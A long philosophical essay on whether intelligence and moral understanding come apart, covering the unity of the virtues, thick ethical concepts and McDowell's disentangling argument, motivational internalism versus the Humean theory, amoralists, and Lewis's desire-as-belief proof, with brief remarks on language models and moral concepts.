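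He can reply to Geach and Foot that the brave glutton and the brave criminal have only natural courage. This is a fair reply about those two, but it does not account for a doctor who is honest, kind and brave with her patients and understands exactly why she should be, yet bullies her children at home. Nothing about her work suggests that she has only the natural versions of these virtues.

Badhwar (1996), in *The Limited Unity of Virtue*, keeps part of Aristotle's claim, arguing that the virtues go together within one area of life but not across all of them. The blog post *What's up with the unity of the virtues?* (2021) explains that, on this view, virtue in one area doesn't imply virtue in any other, but does imply the absence of vice and ignorance in most other areas. A person may therefore be kind to friends and colleagues but thoughtless towards strangers. If she is truly kind and just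 to her friends, however, she could not be vicious towards everyone else.

The limited thesis allows for the uneven people we meet, and it explains why we would be suspicious of a friend's kindness if we learned that he was cruel to everyone else. But the word "most" makes the thesis difficult to test. The doctor's family might be one of the exceptions, or her cruelty at home might show that she never understood what was good about being kind to her patients. We would need a way to choose between these explanations without assuming the thesis.

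Others defend more of Aristotle's original claim. Julia Annas treats the unity of the virtues as an ideal that people can approach but do not reach. Daniel Russell agrees that it describes a model of virtue, and calls it "wildly implausible" as a description of actual people. Drefcinski thinks this concedes too much, since Aristotle names Pericles as someone people considered practically wise. He argues that virtue comes in degrees and that the doctrine applies mainly to courage, temperance, justice and practical wisdom. On this view, an irritable war hero is not a counterexample, but the doctor who bullies her children still is, unless her injustice at home is slight.

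Badhwar's view fits her better, but it creates a problem for Aristotle, who defined practical wisdom as good deliberation about life in general. If people can be wise in one area and not in another, bad character need not distort all of a person's practical judgement. Despite his greed, Bacon might have judged wisely in disputes where nobody had offered him anything.

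## Whether description can be separated from evaluation

A woman who says that her neighbour was cruel to his dog condemns him, but she also tells us that he made the dog suffer, or was at least ready to. If she had said only that he did something wrong, she could have meant that he sold the dog after promising to keep it. Philosophers call "cruel" a thick concept because it seems to both describe and evaluate. They call "wrong" a thin concept because it evaluates an act but barely describes it. Bernard Williams introduced the terms in 1985. "Brave", "selfish", "rude" and "generous" are also thick concepts, and "bribe" arguably is too.

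Hume thought we have to look inward to find the vice in a murder, but cruelty seems to be something we could find in the murder itself. Concepts like cruelty both describe and evaluate. If the description cannot be separated from the evaluation, someone who did not grasp the evaluation would also miss some of the facts. Intelligence and moral understanding would then already overlap at describing, the first of the five steps between the facts and the action.

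Philippa Foot used the word "rude" in 1958 to attack Hume's law. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thick Ethical Concepts*, she argued that nobody can consistently accept that a remark causes offence by showing a lack of respect and yet deny that it is rude. The premise is factual, but calling the remark rude condemns it. Critics reply with words such as "lewd", which express values many people reject. By Foot's reasoning, anyone who accepts that a dance is an overt sexual display would have to call it lewd, and therefore bad in some way, yet many people accept that it is a sexual display and deny that it is bad. Foot could insist that the dance is lewd whatever they call it, just as a dried plum is a prune even to someone who hates the word. But then something can be lewd without being bad, so the argument does not derive an evaluation from a fact.

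### McDowell's outsider

A more influential argument comes from a 1981 paper by John McDowell. Blomberg (2007), in *Disentangling The Thick Concept Argument*, reconstructs it as an attack on non-cognitivists, who deny that moral judgements are beliefs. Applied to "cruel", it runs as follows:

1. Suppose that "cruel" has two separate parts: a purely factual description, which settles what acts the word applies to, and a condemnation of those acts.
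2. Then an outsider could learn the description by itself. She could tell which new acts people would call cruel without even trying to understand why they condemn cruelty.
3. No outsider could do this.
4. So "cruel" has no such factual part.

Step 3 is attractive because it is hard to describe cruelty without evaluating it. "Causes severe pain" also applies to dentists. "Causes unnecessary pain" excludes them, but to apply it we have to decide what the pain is for and whether that purpose is worth it. Cruel acts also vary widely. A joke can be cruel, and so can leaving a lonely father's letters unanswered. Some philosophers conclude that cruel acts have nothing in common except what is bad about them, a view they call shapelessness.

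We have not found a factual description of what cruel acts have in common, but that is weak evidence that none exists. People used the word "water" for thousands of years before chemists discovered that water is H2O. Cruel acts might likewise share a complicated factual pattern that nobody has yet worked out.

### The anthropologist

Anthropologists seem able to learn to apply a community's evaluative concepts without sharing its values, which step 3 rules out. For example, an anthropologist might spend two years in a village where people admire chastity and see nothing admirable in it herself. By the second year, she could still predict whom the villagers will call chaste, even in cases they have never discussed.

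The anthropologist is not a counterexample, because McDowell allows that an outsider need not share a community's admiration. His outsider does not try to understand that admiration, whereas the anthropologist has presumably asked people at length why they think as they do. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thick Concepts* reports Williams's view that an anthropologist must at least grasp the point of the word imaginatively.

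Suppose, then, that her colleague never asks why. He records what people wore, where they went, who was with them and whether the villagers called them chaste, and he looks for patterns. The Oxford philosopher R. M. Hare thought this could work. He wrote that a hard-bitten person who does not value kindness could still notice that a newcomer resembles the people others call kind, and predict that they will call the newcomer kind too. Blomberg fairly objects that Hare assumes "kind" has a descriptive sense, which is the point at issue, but step 3 depends on the opposite assumption. The colleague's success depends on whether a new case resembles the old ones in its facts or only in what the villagers think of it. If the resemblance is factual, enough records should reveal it; otherwise, he will go wrong as soon as something unusual happens.

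The colleague could also learn to predict what will shock the villagers. McDowell would not count this as separating description from evaluation, because the factual part of the concept is supposed to exist independently of anyone's values, and the colleague would be tracking the villagers' values. But he would be treating those values as facts about other people, which clever people often do. The doctor who kept Ruth calm with technical language would be good at it. So even if McDowell's argument succeeds, it shows only that using a thick concept well requires understanding an evaluative outlook, but not that it requires sharing one.

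Language models learn words from a huge number of examples, so they might offer a better test. *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (2026) compares models' internal activity with moral categories taken from short vignettes, and finds that the models distinguish these categories much as human labellers do. But the categories, such as care and fairness, are broad, and a model could distinguish them well and still misapply the word "cruel".

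*Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* (2026) describes a hiring manager who asks a model which applicant is the most "qualified". The word could refer to productivity or to how well someone would fit into the team, and the model may settle on one reading and present it as the only one. The paper compares this danger with what Bell calls "descriptive masquerade", in which a value judgement passes for plain description, as often happens with "obesity". It warns about hidden evaluations but does not measure how accurately models use thick words.

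Neither paper bears directly on step 3, and even a model that used "cruel" perfectly would not refute it. Models learn from text in which people praise, condemn and argue about their reasons, so they have been exposed to far more of our evaluative outlook than McDowell's outsider has. A fair test would be to train a model only on neutral descriptions of acts, each labelled "cruel" or "not cruel", and then give it unusual new cases.

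### Kindness without a rulebook

In an earlier paper, *Virtue and Reason*, McDowell (1979) argued that nobody can write down what a virtuous person knows. He describes kindness as a reliable sensitivity to what situations require. Suppose a woman misses a pleasant party to comfort a friend who is in trouble. A rule that friends in trouble come before parties would fit this case, but on another evening comforting the friend might mean breaking a promise to somebody else, who has a right to her help. A kind person has to notice that this right then matters most. McDowell thinks that however carefully we drew up the rules, we would eventually meet a case where applying them mechanically struck us as wrong.

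McDowell argues that people can use "kind" consistently without a rule to guide them, and he draws on an example from Ludwig Wittgenstein. A pupil who has learned to "add 2" writes 2, 4, 6 and so on correctly up to 1000, then continues 1004, 1008, and insists that he is doing the same thing as before. Nothing he wrote earlier ruled this out. McDowell concludes that even in arithmetic, people stay in step because they share a sense of what counts as going on in the same way, not because a rule compels them. If arithmetic can be objective on this basis, judgements of kindness can be too.

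Elstein and Hurka (2009), in *From Thick to Thin*, point out that this argument does not help show that thick concepts are indivisible. If moral judgements cannot be reduced to rules, that is as true of judgements about what is "good" or "right" as it is of judgements about what is "kind". So "kind" might still combine "good" with a description, and be irreducible to rules because "good" cannot be reduced to them.

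The argument does not separate moral understanding from intelligence either, since McDowell thinks that continuing a series of numbers requires the same sort of judgement. But if he is right, a clever person with no moral sense could not make up for the lack by memorising a code of conduct.

### Taking "selfish" apart

Elstein and Hurka accept step 3 of the disentangling argument, at least for the thick concepts that matter in ethics. They object that McDowell considers only the simplest way of dividing a concept, in which the description alone settles what the word applies to. A description can instead narrow the possibilities and leave the rest to the evaluation. They analyse one sense of "selfish", which concerns acts and not motives, roughly like this:

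- **Evaluation:** the act is wrong.
- **Description:** what makes it wrong is some feature it has because it brings about the agent's own happiness rather than other people's.

The description does not specify which feature. A strict impartialist thinks it is wrong to prefer your own happiness to any greater happiness of others, while a more lenient person thinks you may favour yourself to some extent. They share the concept of selfishness but apply it differently:

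| The agent chooses | Strict impartialist | More lenient person |
|---|---|---|
| 10 units of happiness for himself over 11 for others | selfish | not selfish |
| 10 units for himself over 1,000 for others | selfish | selfish |

An outsider who knew only the description could tell that pointless vandalism is not selfish in this sense. But she could not tell whether preferring 10 units to 11 was selfish until she learned which preferences the speakers considered wrong. So she cannot always tell where the concept applies, as McDowell says, even though it divides cleanly into "wrong" and a description.

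"Courageous" contains a second evaluation. On one account, a courageous act is good because the agent accepts harm, or the risk of it, for the sake of goods that outweigh the harm, so we have to know what is worth a risk before we can recognise courage. A burglar who crosses an icy roof to steal a necklace would not count as courageous. Socrates also ties courage to knowledge in Plato's *Protagoras*.

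I think this successfully answers the disentangling argument, but it supports the view that the capacities are separate less than one might expect. Elstein and Hurka separate the descriptive and evaluative parts of the concept, but they agree that nobody can tell which acts are selfish without making a moral judgement or knowing which judgements other people make. A mind that could do neither couldn't use the word "selfish", however much it knew about who got what.

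### Whether the evaluation belongs to the word

Simon Blackburn argues that we can't criticise some thick concepts unless we separate description from evaluation. His example is "cute", said of grown women. The men who say it are responding with admiration or desire to a childlike, unthreatening manner. We want to say that they have noticed something real and that their attitude to it is objectionable, which seems impossible if the description and evaluation in "cute" are inseparable. But someone who thinks they are inseparable can reply that "cute" still implies something about a childlike manner, and that this manner is no reason to admire an adult.

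Blackburn also observes that the same word can praise in one context and criticise in another. "Frugal" is usually a compliment, but not for someone whose main job is to offer hospitality.

Pekka Väyrynen, who wrote the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on thick concepts (revised January 2025), thinks that evaluation is not part of the meaning of a thick word such as "chaste". People who reject traditional sexual morality are equally reluctant to say that Isolde is chaste, to say that she isn't, or to ask whether she is. If approval were part of what "chaste" means, denying that she is chaste should not commit them to approving of chastity. His explanation is that approval is a background assumption, which speakers take for granted because most people who use the word approve of chastity. Speakers can also drop such assumptions, as when someone complains that this year's carnival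 was fun but not lewd and hopes for better next year.

However, some evidence suggests that badness is part of the meaning of words like "selfish". It sounds very odd to say that taking the last piece of cake is selfish but not bad in any way, and a 2021 experiment by Willemsen and Reuter found that ordinary speakers react the same way to such sentences. Väyrynen replies that some background assumptions are also hard to cancel outright, even though speakers can suspend them less directly, as in the carnival example.

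Väyrynen also attributes the difficulty of paraphrasing thick words to their dependence on context. How offensive a remark must be to count as rude depends on the company, and what counts as generous depends on whether we are talking about money or time. "Tall" varies with context too. We can't list the heights that count as tall for children, basketball players and buildings alike, but nobody thinks the word contains a hidden value. So the difficulty of describing cruelty in neutral terms may have little to do with values.

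### Values in science

Hilary Putnam adopted the disentangling argument in *The Collapse of the Fact/Value Dichotomy* (2002), and he also argued against the dichotomy on the ground that scientists rely on value judgements to establish facts. They choose between theories partly by judging whether each is coherent, simple and plausible, because observation alone does not settle the choice. These are judgements about what a theory ought to be like. Putnam's example is a theory of gravity that Alfred North Whitehead published in 1922. It agreed with Einstein's on the familiar observations, but physicists accepted Einstein's theory and rejected Whitehead's some fifty years before anyone thought of an observation that could decide between them.

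If Putnam is right, any intelligence that reasons about facts relies on values of some kind. It would also be harder to dismiss moral judgements as subjective merely because they are evaluations, since scientists relied on evaluations too when they chose Einstein's theory.

But simplicity and coherence are standards for what to believe, while moral values concern how to live and treat others. An embezzler who wonders whether the auditor suspects him will prefer the simplest explanation that fits the evidence, for the same reason a physicist would. That preference gives him no reason to return the money. Barrotta (2016), in *Hume's "law" and the ideal of value-free science*, notes that many scholars who emphasise the role of such "epistemic" values in science are reluctant to give moral values a similar role. Putnam's argument shows that intelligence needs some values, but a person can have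 those without having moral ones.

### The mother-in-law

In *The Idea of Perfection*, an essay in The Yale Review, the novelist and philosopher Iris Murdoch looks for the connection between description and evaluation in ordinary family life. She imagines a mother, M, who thinks her son has married beneath him. M finds her daughter-in-law, D, good-hearted but unpolished, too familiar and tiresomely juvenile. She behaves beautifully to D and lets none of this show. But she admits to herself that she is old-fashioned, possibly snobbish and certainly jealous, and decides to look again. Gradually she comes to see D as refreshingly simple instead of vulgar, and as spontaneous instead of undignified.

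Murdoch adds that the couple may have emigrated, or D may have died, so the change need not come from anything new in D's behaviour. M's own conduct doesn't change either, because it was already perfect. Yet Murdoch thinks M has been morally active throughout, by attending to D patiently and fairly. M is trying to see D "justly or lovingly", not just accurately.

Murdoch's example makes it plausible that moral effort can improve a person's grasp of the facts. Jealousy affects what people notice and remember, and M may now recall that D was brusque only when nervous. A follower of Hume could say instead that M keeps the same picture of D and merely comes to like it, but this doesn't fit the example very well. Murdoch admits that in real life it might be hard to tell whether M was being fair or deluding herself, but anyone who wonders which it was already assumes that there is something to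 get right.

It is less clear that such a grasp requires moral effort. A con artist might study D more patiently than M did, without jealousy to mislead him. He would discover that she is spontaneous and trusting, and use this to rob her. If seeing D justly means seeing what he sees and also wishing her well, then describing her and caring about her are separate. If it means seeing something more, Murdoch needs to say what the con artist has missed.

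Most people are more like M than like the trickster, because their own interests interfere with their judgement. Bacon knew who had given him money and which cases they had before him. Whether he saw the money as a gift or a bribe may have depended less on his intelligence than on his willingness to examine those facts honestly.

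## Whether a moral judgement can motivate by itself

Suppose Bacon did examine the facts honestly and concluded that he ought to refuse the money. That conclusion might have been enough to give him a motive, or he might also have needed a desire to do what he ought to do. Philosophers usually approach the question through three claims:

- **Cognitivism:** moral judgements are beliefs.
- **Motivational internalism:** anyone who sincerely judges that she ought to do something is necessarily motivated, at least to some extent, to do it.
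- **The Humean theory of motivation:** action needs both a belief and a separate desire, and belief alone cannot produce the desire.

Each claim is plausible by itself. People look for evidence about what they ought to do and admit mistakes about it, as they do with other beliefs. If a man says that he ought to visit his mother but never feels any inclination to go, his friends will doubt that he means it. And someone who knows that the shop sells milk won't go there for milk unless she wants some. But if moral judgements are beliefs and guarantee motivation, then some beliefs guarantee desires, which the Humean theory seems to rule out.

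Michael Smith presented this puzzle in his part of *Dispositional Theories of Value* (Smith, Lewis and Johnston, 1989) and built his book *The Moral Problem* (1994) around it. Thirty years later, Smith (2024), in *Rethinking the Moral Problem*, still considers it the central problem of metaethics, the study of what moral judgements are and what could make them true. Most schools give up one of the claims:

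| School | Claim it gives up | If Bacon judges that he ought to refuse |
|---|---|---|
| Non-cognitivists | cognitivism | his judgement is itself something like a desire, so it moves him |
| Externalists | internalism | his judgement is a belief, and moves him only if he also wants to do right |
| Anti-Humeans | the Humean theory | his judgement is a belief, and moves him without help |

Richard Price was an anti-Humean in the eighteenth century. John McDowell is a more recent one, because he thinks a kind person's view of a situation can be enough to move her to act. Others, whom the online philosophy index PhilPapers lists as "besire theorists", think some mental states are both beliefs and desires.

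Specialists are split. Dung's *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?* reports that in the 2020 PhilPapers survey of professional philosophers, 41.18% of metaethicists accepted or leaned towards internalism, 44.80% favoured externalism and 16.74% gave some other answer (respondents could choose more than one). In the same survey, 65.35% of metaethicists favoured moral realism. Dung thinks realists are more likely than others to be externalists, which would make sense, because a fact independent of everyone's feelings might not motivate someone who recognises it.

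### Shopping lists and directions of fit

Smith's argument for the Humean theory builds on a story by the philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe. A man goes round the shops with a list while a detective follows him and writes down what he buys. The list and the record may contain exactly the same words. But if the list says "butter" and the man buys margarine, the mistake is in what he did, whereas if the detective writes "butter" when the man bought margarine, the mistake is in the record. Desires resemble the list and beliefs resemble the record, so philosophers say that they have opposite directions of fit. Gibbons (2009), in *You Gotta Do What You Gotta Do*, sets out Smith's argument roughly like this:

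1. To have a motive is, among other things, to have a goal.
2. To have a goal is to be in a state that the world must fit.
3. To be in a state that the world must fit is to have a desire.
4. So to have a motive is, among other things, to have a desire.

Smith explains the metaphor of fit by describing what happens when people discover that things are not as they believed or wanted. If you believe the kitchen is clean and then see that it is filthy, you will probably stop believing it. But if you want the kitchen to be clean, you will still want this when you see the mess, and you may clean it.

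Gibbons doubts that this explanation works in general. If you hope that your team won last night and then hear that it lost, you stop hoping rather than trying to change the result. Anscombe's shopping list can also be wrong, for instance if it includes shark-fishing tackle when the man is shopping in Oxford, where nobody sells it. And when you want rain and the sky stays clear, the mismatch is not a mistake in the weather.

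Smith's account was only rough, so he could perhaps refine it to cover these cases. Gibbons's more serious worry is that the real difference between the two states may just be that desires dispose people to act and beliefs do not. Distinguishing them this way would assume the Humean theory instead of supporting it. *Humeans, anti-humeans, and motivation* (1987), a reply to the article in which Smith first gave the argument, also denies that the argument settles the dispute in the Humeans' favour.

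An anti-Humean might say that one state can have both directions of fit, because it can be about two things. Bacon's judgement would be a belief that he ought to refuse the money, and it would also dispose him to refuse it. Smith replies that people sometimes keep the belief and lose the disposition. Someone who falls into a deep depression may still believe that she ought to answer her friends' letters, but no longer have any desire to. This is good evidence that the belief and the desire are two states in her, though the belief may still have produced the desire while she was well.

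### Buying milk for tomorrow

Thomas Nagel argued in *The Possibility of Altruism* (1970) that beliefs can produce desires in this way. In Gibbons's version of one of Nagel's cases, you know that you will want milk tomorrow and won't want to go out for it in the morning. It seems reasonable to go to the shop now, even though you don't want any milk today.

Nagel accepted that some desire accompanies every intentional action, but pointed out that people reach some desires by reasoning, while others, such as hunger, just come over them. If you decide to go to the shop because of what you believe about tomorrow, you also want to go. Your motive then includes a desire, as Smith concluded every motive does, but your belief explains why you have that desire.

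In *The Humean Theory of Motivation Reformulated and Defended*, Sinhababu rejects this possibility. He holds that reasoning can change a person's desires only if it starts from another desire. In the milk case, a Humean could say that you have a standing desire for your own future comfort. Nagel would ask about someone who lacked that desire and so refused to take a pill today to prevent agony tomorrow. Most people would call that refusal irrational, not just unusual, though Hume would not.

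Smith replies to Nagel by distinguishing motivating reasons, which explain what a person does, from normative reasons, which are facts that make an action desirable. He says you have only a normative reason to buy the milk today. Gibbons finds this puzzling because your belief about tomorrow might be false. In that case, no fact makes the trip desirable, but your belief still makes it reasonable for you to go.

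Nagel then extended the argument from prudence to morality. He argued that other people's needs give you reasons to act because other people are as real as you are, just as tomorrow's needs give you reasons now because tomorrow is as real as today. If a heavy suitcase falls on a stranger's foot, you have a reason to move it, as you would if it fell on your own.

This extension is less convincing than the case it starts from, because you are the person who will be drinking black coffee tomorrow, but you are not the stranger. An egoist could agree that the stranger is real and has an excellent reason to want the suitcase moved, and still ask why this gives *him* a reason. Nagel thought that an egoist who asks this cannot think of himself as just one person among others. Clarke made a similar complaint about people who cheat others, but a consistent egoist may not mind either objection.

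### Two kinds of doubt about practical reason

Hume argued that moral distinctions cannot come from reason because reason cannot move us. In *Skepticism about Practical Reason* (1986), Christine Korsgaard objected that doubt about whether reason can *motivate* people depends on doubt about its *content*, that is, about whether any principles of reason tell people what to do. Hume considered only two kinds of reasoning, comparing ideas and discovering causes. If there is no other kind, reason cannot tell anyone what to pursue, and it moves people only when they already want something. But if there were also a valid principle of reason requiring people to take each other's interests into account, being moved by it would be part of being rational. Nobody can rule out such a principle just by claiming that reason does not motivate.

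Korsgaard also noticed that even reasoning about means to ends sometimes fails to motivate. A man who wants to live and knows that only surgery will save him may be too frightened to have it. We conclude that he still has a reason to have the operation, but that fear stops him from responding to it. Similarly, a liar who is unmoved by the thought that lying is wrong may be failing to respond to a reason not to lie.

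This removes an objection to moral principles of reason, but it is not an argument that such principles exist. A Humean can also point out that the frightened patient fails by his own standards, because he wants to live, whereas a contented liar may not fail by any standard he accepts.

Immanuel Kant thought he had found such a principle, which requires us to act only in ways that we could will everyone to act. In the *Critique of Practical Reason* (1788), he imagines a ruler who threatens to hang a man unless he gives false evidence against an honest person. Kant thinks the man might not dare to say whether he would refuse, but would admit without hesitation that he *could*, because he knows that he ought to. Kant believed that reason itself produces the feeling that moves people in such cases, which he called respect for the moral law. But he conceded in the *Groundwork of the Metaphysics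 of Morals* (1785) that nobody can explain how. Hume could accept everything that happens in the story and say that the man has a strong desire not to betray an innocent person.

### The amoralist

An amoralist is someone who appears to make correct moral judgements but is unmoved by them. Suppose Nora advises doctors on medical ethics. She gives excellent advice, explains it clearly and handles new cases well. She agrees that she ought to report a friend's dangerous mistake, but feels no inclination to do so, and she is neither depressed nor confused. Externalists argue that because Nora is conceivable, a moral judgement does not guarantee a motive. Whether psychopaths are real amoralists is a separate, empirical question.

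Internalists usually reply that Nora does not sincerely judge that she ought to report the mistake. R. M. Hare suggested that people like her use moral words in an "inverted commas" sense, so Nora means only that other people call it right to report the mistake. Dung mentions another version, on which amoralists lack real competence with moral concepts.

Hare's suggestion fits a cynic who repeats conventional opinions, but it doesn't fit Nora very well. She might conclude that everyone else at the hospital is wrong about a case and persuade them with good arguments, and then she would not be reporting what other people call right. She could also have all six abilities on Hills's list.

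Smith warned externalists not to rely too much on examples like this. He imagined a person, blind from birth, with a device that lets him apply colour words as accurately as anyone else. Some philosophers would say that he judges tomatoes to be red, and others would say that he cannot, because he has never seen red. If his accuracy does not settle that question, Nora's accuracy does not settle whether she makes moral judgements.

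As Dung points out, even strong internalists usually accept that someone could talk and reason as Nora does without being moved. They deny only that such a person is making genuine moral judgements. Strandberg (2024), in *Smith on the Practicality and Objectivity of Moral Judgments*, describes a reading of internalism as a rule for classifying judgements. We call a woman a widow only if her spouse has died, but nothing about her has to have caused the death. Similarly, we might call a belief a moral judgement only if a suitable desire accompanies it, even if the belief did nothing to produce the desire. On that reading, cognitivism, internalism and the Humean theory could all be true. But we could not then use internalism to work out whether intelligent people will be good. If Nora had no motive to report the mistake, her opinion that she ought to report it would just not be called a moral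 judgement. Dung makes the same point about intelligent machines.

A better argument for internalism is that a person's motivation usually changes when their moral judgement changes. Suppose Tom has always eaten meat, but a friend convinces him that it is wrong to support factory farming. If Tom is a good person, he will soon have some motivation to stop eating meat. Externalists can explain this by saying that he already wanted to do whatever was right. Smith objected that Tom would then care about the animals only as a way to do the right thing, whereas good people care about them directly. He called this concern with doing right for its own sake a fetish.

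Strandberg has defended externalism against this argument. One possible defence is that the two kinds of concern can coexist. Parents who don't know which treatment their sick child needs may want to choose the right one, whatever it turns out to be, and nobody would accuse them of caring more about correct medical decisions than about the child. Tom's general wish to do right could likewise lead him to pay attention to the animals, and then to care about them for their own sake.

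Strandberg also has an explanation for why it sounds odd to say "I ought to visit my mother, but I have no inclination to." If a teacher says that some of her students passed, people assume that not all of them did, although her words don't entail it. Similarly, people who hear a man say he ought to visit his mother assume he has some inclination to go. If this is right, the oddity comes from what listeners normally expect, not from what a moral judgement is.

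### Adding a condition

Many internalists now defend weaker versions, in which a moral judgement guarantees motivation only if the person meets some condition. Smith's version is that anyone who judges an action right is either motivated to do it or "practically irrational". This allows for cases where depression, addiction or weakness of will leaves someone unmotivated. Others require only that the person be psychologically normal.

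These conditions can easily make the claim less interesting. If a "normal" person is just a typical one, conditional internalism is compatible with moral judgement and motivation being separate states that usually go together. If a "rational" person is by definition someone moved by her moral judgements, the claim is empty. Smith therefore needed an independent account of rationality, which he gave in *The Moral Problem*:

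1. If it is right for people to act in a certain way in certain circumstances, they have a reason to do it.
2. What we have reason to do is what we would want ourselves to do if we were fully rational. A fully rational person has no false beliefs and all the relevant true ones, and her desires form a coherent and unified set.
3. So a person who judges an action right believes that she would want to do it if she were fully rational.
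4. If she believes this but doesn't want to do it, her attitudes do not fit together, and she is to that extent irrational.

This is an attractive explanation of what has gone wrong with the person who no longer feels any pull to answer her friends' letters. By her own judgement, she lacks a desire that she would have if she were thinking clearly. Beliefs and desires remain separate states, so Smith can say that he keeps all three claims. But he can say this only because his Humean theory is weaker than Sinhababu's, in that it allows a rational person to acquire a desire because of what she believes about her fully rational self.

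The account also has to explain how moral judgements can be objective. If fully rational people could want different things, what was right for one person might not be right for another in the same circumstances. Smith therefore claimed that all fully rational people would converge on the same desires. But in 2024 he acknowledged that people can apparently want very different things without incoherence. He now thinks the book's route to his theory of value "leads to a dead end", and he hopes to base a better one on what it is to be an agent at all.

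Strandberg also argues that Smith has not clearly shown that moral judgements are both objective and motivating for rational people. Copp (1997), in *Belief, reason, and motivation*, rejects an earlier premise of the account, that what we have reason to do is what we would want if we were fully rational.

Smith's account would bring motivation much closer to intelligence if it worked. Nora would have a defect in her reasoning, and so would Bacon if he judged a bribe wrong but felt no pull to refuse it. But if fully rational people would not converge on the same desires, a perfectly coherent and well-informed Bacon might want money and status above everything else. The account would then give no reason to think he would be more honest if he were more rational.

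### Lewis's proof against desire as belief

David Lewis tried to refute one kind of anti-Humean with mathematics. In *Desire as belief* (Lewis 1999, first published in 1988), he imagines a philosophy department choosing between two candidates, Meane and Neiss. Neiss is your friend and a pleasure to work with. Meane is unpleasant but slightly better at philosophy. You reluctantly vote for Meane because you believe that hiring Meane would be good. A belief seems to have moved you against all your desires. Lewis answers that your wish to have Neiss as a colleague is a warm desire and your wish to hire the best candidate is a cold one, and that cold desires can move people too.

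So Lewis counts any state that moves a person as a desire. An anti-Humean can accept this and say that some desires are simply beliefs about what is good, or at least that the two necessarily go together. Lewis made this precise using decision theory, the mathematical theory of rational choice. A *credence* is a degree of belief between 0, for certainly false, and 1, for certainly true. For any claim $A$, such as "Meane gets the job":

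- $C(A)$ is the person's credence that $A$ is true.
- $A^\circ$ is the claim that it would be good if $A$ were true.
- $C(A^\circ \mid A)$ is her credence that $A$ is good, given that $A$ is true.
- $V(A)$ is how much she desires that $A$ be true, on a scale from 0 to 1.

The desire-as-belief thesis is that, for any rational person and any claim $A$,

$$V(A) = C(A^\circ)$$

For example, if you are 80% confident that it would be good to hire Meane, you should desire it to degree 0.8.

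The proof also needs a rule for calculating $V$. "Meane gets the job" could come true in many ways, some better than others, so its value is an average of theirs, weighted by how likely each is if Meane gets the job. Writing $w$ for a complete way the world might be and $u(w)$ for its value, the rule is

$$V(A) = \sum_w C(w \mid A)\, u(w)$$

Williams (2010), in *Counterfactual desire as belief*, restates the simpler of Lewis's two proofs. Lewis (1999), in *Desire as belief II*, gave it in a paper first published in 1996:

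1. Suppose that you learn that $A$ is true. Your new credence in anything is your old credence in it given $A$. The weights in the average were already credences given $A$, so they do not change, and neither does $V(A)$. Lewis's critics call this assumption invariance.
2. The desire-as-belief thesis must still hold after you learn $A$. So $V(A)$ must now equal your new credence that $A$ is good, which is $C(A^\circ \mid A)$.
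3. Before you learned $A$, the thesis made $V(A)$ equal to $C(A^\circ)$. Since $V(A)$ has not changed, the two credences must be equal:

$$C(A^\circ \mid A) = C(A^\circ)$$

4. So whether $A$ is true can make no difference to how confident you are that $A$ is good. This independence must hold for every rational set of credences, including those you reach by learning something.
5. But learning something can destroy the independence, so the thesis is false.

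A numerical example makes the last step easier to follow. Suppose you have a credence of 1/2 that Meane will get the job and, independently, a credence of 1/2 that hiring Meane would be good. You then have a credence of 1/4 in each of the four combinations. A reliable colleague who knows the result tells you, "If they haven't hired Meane, they've missed something good." You learn that Meane has the job, or that hiring Meane would be good, or both. This rules out the combination in which Meane wasn't hired and hiring Meane would not be good, so your credence in each of the other three rises to 1/3.

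| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Meane hired, and this is good | 1/4 | 1/3 |
| Meane hired, and this is not good | 1/4 | 1/3 |
| Meane not hired, but it would be good | 1/4 | 1/3 |
| Meane not hired, and it would not be good | 1/4 | 0 |
| **Credence that hiring Meane is good** | **1/2** | **2/3** |
| **The same credence, given that Meane is hired** | **1/2** | **1/2** |

The two credences at the bottom were equal before the colleague spoke but no longer are. According to the desire-as-belief thesis, you should now desire to degree 2/3 that Meane be hired. If you then learn that Meane has the job, your credence that this is good falls to 1/2, so your desire should too. But by invariance, learning that Meane has the job cannot change how much you desire it.

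Williams notes that the four credences need not be equal, because the proof works whenever all four are above zero. He thinks that anti-Humeans have already lost if their thesis holds only for people who have ruled out one of the combinations. Saying that desire is only roughly equal to credence in goodness doesn't help either, because the gap can be large. Bradley and List (2009), in *Desire-as-belief revisited*, use a different piece of news, that $A$ and $A^\circ$ are not both true. If your four credences start at 1/4, then after this news your credence that $A$ is good is 1/3, but your credence that $A$ is good given that $A$ is true is zero.

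### What "A is good" might mean

Lewis treats "it would be good to hire Meane" as a claim with a fixed meaning, like "it is raining". Several replies reject this assumption.

*Against Lewis on 'Desire as Belief'* (Campbell, 2017) argues that someone who accepts the thesis should read "$A$ is good" as a disguised conditional, so that their credence in it is their credence that things are good given $A$. Learning $A$ then makes no difference to this credence, because it is already conditional on $A$. This reading avoids the contradiction in the example, where "things turn out well" now replaces "hiring Meane would be good". If you learn that either Meane is hired or things turn out well, your credence that things turn out well rises from 1/2 to 2/3. But your credence that things turn out well given that Meane is hired stays at 1/2, and for Campbell that is your credence that hiring Meane is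 good.

But Lewis argued in 1976 that no claim can have a credence that always matches a conditional credence in this way. If he was right, there is no such claim for "$A$ is good" to express. Campbell replies that this earlier result is controversial and would in any case be a different argument against the thesis. That seems fair, but the thesis still depends on whether the 1976 result holds.

Hájek and Pettit suggest in *Desire Beyond Belief* (2004) that the meaning of "$A$ is good" may depend on the state of mind of the person who thinks it. On a simple subjectivist theory, for example, "hiring Meane would be good" means "I approve of hiring Meane". When your attitudes change, the sentence expresses a different claim, so Lewis cannot assume that your credences before and after the colleague's remark are in the same claim.

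Lewis anticipated this reply and called it "too easy". If we can choose a new claim for each state of mind, we can almost always find one whose credence happens to match the desire, but nothing would make it a claim about what is objectively good. Hájek and Pettit answer by appealing to theories of what is *right*. Many philosophers think that the right option for a doctor is the one with the best expected results according to her own credences. Which option is right then depends on her state of mind, even though how good it is for a patient to recover doesn't depend on it. So an objectivist about goodness can use their reply, provided that the doctor is moved by a belief about what is right.

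### Whether learning leaves value unchanged

Byrne and Hájek (1997), in *David Hume, David Lewis, and decision theory*, suggest that anti-Humeans adopt causal decision theory. Lewis's average weights each outcome by how likely it is given that $A$ *is* true, while causal decision theory uses how likely it would be if $A$ *were* true. These can differ. If Oswald did not shoot Kennedy, someone else did, but if Oswald had not shot him, Kennedy would probably have survived. Learning $A$ can change the causal weights, so the proof no longer works as it stands.

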